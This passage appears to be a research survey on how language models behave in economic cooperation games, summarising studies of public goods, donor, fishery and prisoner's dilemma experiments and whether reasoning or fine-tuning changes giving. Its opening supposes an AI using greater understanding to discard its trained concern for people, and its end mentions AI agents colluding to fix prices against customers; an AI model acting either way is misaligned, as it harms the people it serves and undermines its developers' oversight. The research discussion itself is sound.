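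A wiser mind might notice more opportunities to gain by cooperating, which would make it a better partner for as long as the gains lasted. It might also reason its way to treating others' suffering as it treats its own, but only if it already cared about that kind of consistency or fairness. The outcome is harder to predict for a mind with mixed motives. An AI that had some concern for people and wanted to keep it could become kinder through reflection, while one that regarded the same concern as a leftover from training might use its greater understanding to get rid of it.

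## Language models in games of giving and sharing

Researchers can put the same language model in the same situation hundreds of times, which lets them measure whether more capable or more heavily trained models cooperate more. Most of their experiments use games from economics in which a player can give something up so that others gain more than the player loses.

In a public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a common pool. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players each have 100 points and either contribute all of them or keep them all. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among the four, including any who gave nothing. If three players contribute and the fourth doesn't, the pool of 300 becomes 600, everyone receives 150, and the fourth player ends the round with 250. If the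 fourth had contributed too, everyone would have ended with 200.

| Others who contribute | Your points if you contribute | Your points if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

Keeping your points always earns you 50 more than contributing them, just as defecting always earns more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. But four players who all contribute earn twice as much as four who all keep their points.

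In the donor game, one player decides how much to give to another, who receives twice that amount. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't repay the gift, but later donors can see how a player has treated others. In the fishery game, several players share a lake, and the fish they leave in it multiply.

### Advice passed between generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran the donor game with groups of 12 agents, all using the same model. Each agent started with 10 units and wrote a strategy before playing 12 rounds. Donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the receiver of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The richer half then survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations with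 the model unchanged, so only the written strategies evolved.

On average, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer over the generations, which means they gave more. Groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved little, and groups of GPT-4o agents gave less and less. The selection rule was the same for all three, so the difference came from the models. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, though they did not test this rigorously.

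Even among Claude groups, cooperation depended on how much the first generation gave. In the three runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away at least 50% of its units on average. In the two where it failed, the first generation gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that there is a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one. When they let donors give up some of their own units to reduce a recipient's, Claude groups did even better. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer units.

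### Emptying the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested models in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch and then talk to each other. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each copy takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each tries to take 12, the lake holds 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and it is empty in the third.

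For each model, Piatti and colleagues ran this game and two equivalent ones, about a pasture and a polluted river, five times each. GPT-4o groups preserved the resource for the full 12 months in eight of 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus groups in seven and GPT-4 Turbo groups in six. Qwen-110B groups did so in three runs and GPT-4 groups in one. The other eight models in the main comparison never did, and most of them exhausted the resource in the first month.

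More capable models tended to cooperate better in the fishing game. But even selfish fishers benefit from leaving fish for next year, so the game rewards foresight, unlike a single public goods round. Groups also did much better when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike, an idea Piatti and colleagues took from a theory of moral judgement. But the added sentence, as quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also gives the exact catch above which the stock will shrink, so it may have helped the agents with arithmetic as much as with moral reasoning.

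Cooperation also failed more often when a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

### Reasoning models that gave less

By 2025 developers were selling reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado compared models from four companies, with and without this feature, and ran each game 100 times with each model. Besides the public goods game, they used a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model divides 100 points between itself and a partner who has no say in the split.

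| Model without reasoning / with reasoning | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to the public good | Average share given in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

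The reasoning version gave less in every comparison, but the difference varied widely in size. Li and Shirado assume that the paired models share much of their training, but o1 may differ from GPT-4o in other ways. The Claude comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because it uses one model with reasoning switched on or off. Its effect in the first two games was small. But making GPT-4o itself reason in 15 steps reduced its contributions in the public goods game from 96% to 33%.

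In a single round, a player who wants points should keep them, but Li and Shirado had not told the models to maximise their points. Better calculation alone may therefore not explain the reasoning models' choices. In one trial, GPT-4o's own plan for thinking the problem through ended with a step to "ensure self-interest". Reasoning seems to have led it to adopt the goal of maximising its own points, as well as to work out the best move for doing so.

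Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play a repeated game in groups of four, in which each player could keep points or contribute them to the group. The game ran for ten rounds, but the players weren't told how long it would last. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These totals appear to be gains over what a group would have had if every player kept everything, since four players who always contributed would gain 4,000. In mixed groups, the o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

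In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round, and whatever they put into the shared pool grew by 60%. In each round, they chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without this option. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in the experiment on which the game was based. The other three models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and its groups eventually gave nothing.

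By contrast, another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, giving 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The figure for high comes from a single run, but the trend does not support the idea that more reasoning always means less giving.

### Newer models

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In games played only once, the five newer models defected nearly every time, including the two without extended reasoning. GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Among the newer models, the earlier gap in cooperation between those with and without extended reasoning had therefore closed. They speculate that this happened because developers now train all their models on written-out reasoning.

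The instruction to maximise points probably contributed as well. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas, where it had no stated goal. But the payoffs and the rest of the prompt also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the instruction.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that cooperating could be in a player's interest. In one version, partners played repeated rounds, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In another, players could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew. In a third, players could agree on payments that depended on what each did. The researchers also simulated selection, letting models that earned more become more common in the population. The payoffs below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

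| Version of the game | Average payoff with all six models equally common | Average payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection therefore reduced the little cooperation there was in the single games and made it nearly complete in the others. The models usually justified their choices by their own gain, so they seem to have cooperated as a means to that gain. But cooperation was not automatic, even where reputation could in theory sustain it. When players changed partners every round and could see each other's records, payoffs reached only 0.23 to 0.32.

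*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them repeated for ten rounds. The models were similarly good at competing and coordinating, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it used extended reasoning.

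The overall range is less exact than it looks, because the 16 mostly cheaper models played one another as well as fixed programs, while the nine leading models played only fixed programs, with one trial for each combination. A model that returns cooperation will cooperate more if its partners do. But differences between partners can't explain the extremes, because after a partner had cooperated, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2%.

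Two of Affonso's comparisons come close to isolating the effect of reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39% to 40% of cases with or without extended thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of cases without it and 26.5% with it. Neither model showed the large drop that Li and Shirado found for some models in single games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that three recent reasoning models tended to give more weight to a partner's strategy than models without reasoning did. This would make them cooperate more with reciprocators and less with defectors.

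The pattern from 2025 therefore doesn't hold in general. Newer models mostly defect in single games when told to maximise their points, whether or not they reason at length. In repeated games, some very capable models cooperate a lot. The newest models tested already have several successors, and the opposite trends at OpenAI and Google make it unwise to guess how these successors would behave.

### Cooperation in the last round

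Affonso's games had a known length of ten rounds, so defecting in the last round could not provoke retaliation. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a terminal value, and notes that they mention fairness in their written reasoning even in the last round.

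An agent that cooperated only for later gains should stop once there are none, so continuing to cooperate is some evidence of a drive or a value. But Affonso acknowledges that the models may not have applied the argument about last rounds. If Opus 4.6 does value cooperation, its developer may have trained it to. Its behaviour would then show that training can instil this value, not that optimisation produces it unprompted.

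### Inherited or worked out

Every result from language models raises this difficulty, because the models learn from human writing that is full of advice to share, stories about betrayal and discussions of tit-for-tat, and developers then train them to be helpful. A model that contributes to a common pool may have calculated that contributing increases its payoff, or it may be imitating what a decent person in its training data would do.

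Models could also inherit defection from human text. Textbooks explain that a rational player keeps its points, and a model that reasons like a textbook may reach the same conclusion. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes models that withheld help even though they lost nothing by helping. In their private reasoning, they treated help as something to bargain with, although sharing freely was better than any trade. An inherited habit of haggling would explain this more easily than good optimisation would.

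Resemblance to human behaviour doesn't settle whether cooperation follows from optimisation either. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), cooperation in groups of agents declined early and then levelled off, as it does in human groups, but the individual agents did not behave like individual people.

#### Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can separate the possible sources of giving by comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with later versions of the same model. Li and Shirado suggested that models give spontaneously because training with human feedback rewards cooperative answers. If so, base models should cooperate less.

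In at least some small models, the tendency to cooperate comes from predicting text, and later training restrains it. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examined Llama-3-8B in a prisoner's dilemma by reading off the answer it leaned towards at each layer of its network. The base model's leaning towards cooperation rose to about 99% and stayed there. The version trained to follow instructions developed a similar leaning but turned back towards defection in the final layer.

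*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of seven open model families: a base version, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds together. When they could see the last 40 rounds, the base models contributed in 57% to 60% of public goods decisions, depending on the payoffs. The fine-tuned versions contributed in 34% to 43%, and the versions with further training in 31% to 42%.

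Fine-tuning also made the models respond more to payoffs. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players could pay to benefit others, base models gave about 54% of the time, whether a gift was worth 2.4 times its cost or only 1.1 times. Because this rate was close to one half and barely changed with the size of the benefit, it may reflect a poor grasp of the game more than generosity. But poor understanding can't be the whole explanation, since base models cooperated in 70% to 87% of cases in two of the other games.

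*The Memory Curse* (2026) found that models can cooperate less when they see more past rounds. Liu and colleagues found that extending the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, about 8 after fine-tuning and about 11 after further training.

These results count against the idea that training after the base stage generally makes models more cooperative. But the prompts told the players to earn points over the long run, and a model trained to follow instructions will pursue that goal more faithfully. The fine-tuned models may therefore have been more obedient rather than more selfish. The largest model had about 8 billion parameters. The big differences between developers in Affonso's experiments also suggest that other kinds of training can make models more cooperative.

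#### Changing the wording and the payoffs

A model that works out its choice from the payoffs should change that choice when the payoffs change, but not when only the story does. Current models can be far from this consistent. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave about 94% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game and cooperated in 99.5% to 100% of its choices in the public goods game of *The Memory Curse*. But in Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 22% after a partner had defected.

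Those games differed in their rules as well as their wording, so comparing them is not a controlled test. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the prompt and the payoffs within their game, and Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated while o1-mini still defected. Li and Shirado found that o1 contributed somewhat more when everyone started with more points, although selfish players would still have done better by keeping their points.

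*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models on a single prisoner's dilemma, varying only the stated similarity between the model and its partner, from 0% to 100%. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. A GPT model defected at every level. A Claude model cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but never cooperated at 100%.

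The six models behaved as an agent following evidential decision theory would when facing near-copies of itself. They might have reasoned their way to this behaviour, or learned it from the many published discussions of the problem or from the human habit of favouring one's own kind. Varying the payoffs would help to distinguish these explanations. If a model is calculating, a stronger incentive to defect should raise the similarity it requires before it cooperates, by an amount the theory can predict. A learned preference for similar partners would not necessarily shift this way.

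#### Agents without human data

The cleanest comparison is with agents that have never seen human text, such as the small networks that learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Optimisation can therefore sometimes produce cooperation without human examples to copy.

That result can't show where a language model's cooperation comes from, because the networks had learned only one game. A more direct test would train the same network twice on the same set of dilemmas, once from random weights and once from a language model's weights. If both versions ended up cooperating in the same games, the payoffs would be the likely cause. If only the second cooperated, or if it kept giving where giving didn't raise its payoff, inheritance would be the better explanation. So far, every agent with a language model's general abilities has learned from people, so the games would have to be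 simple enough for a network starting from random weights to learn.

### Cooperation with outsiders

These experiments measure how well players treat one another, and the players are often copies of the same model. Vallinder and Hughes point out that cooperation between agents isn't always desirable, since agents working for rival firms might fix prices at their customers' expense.
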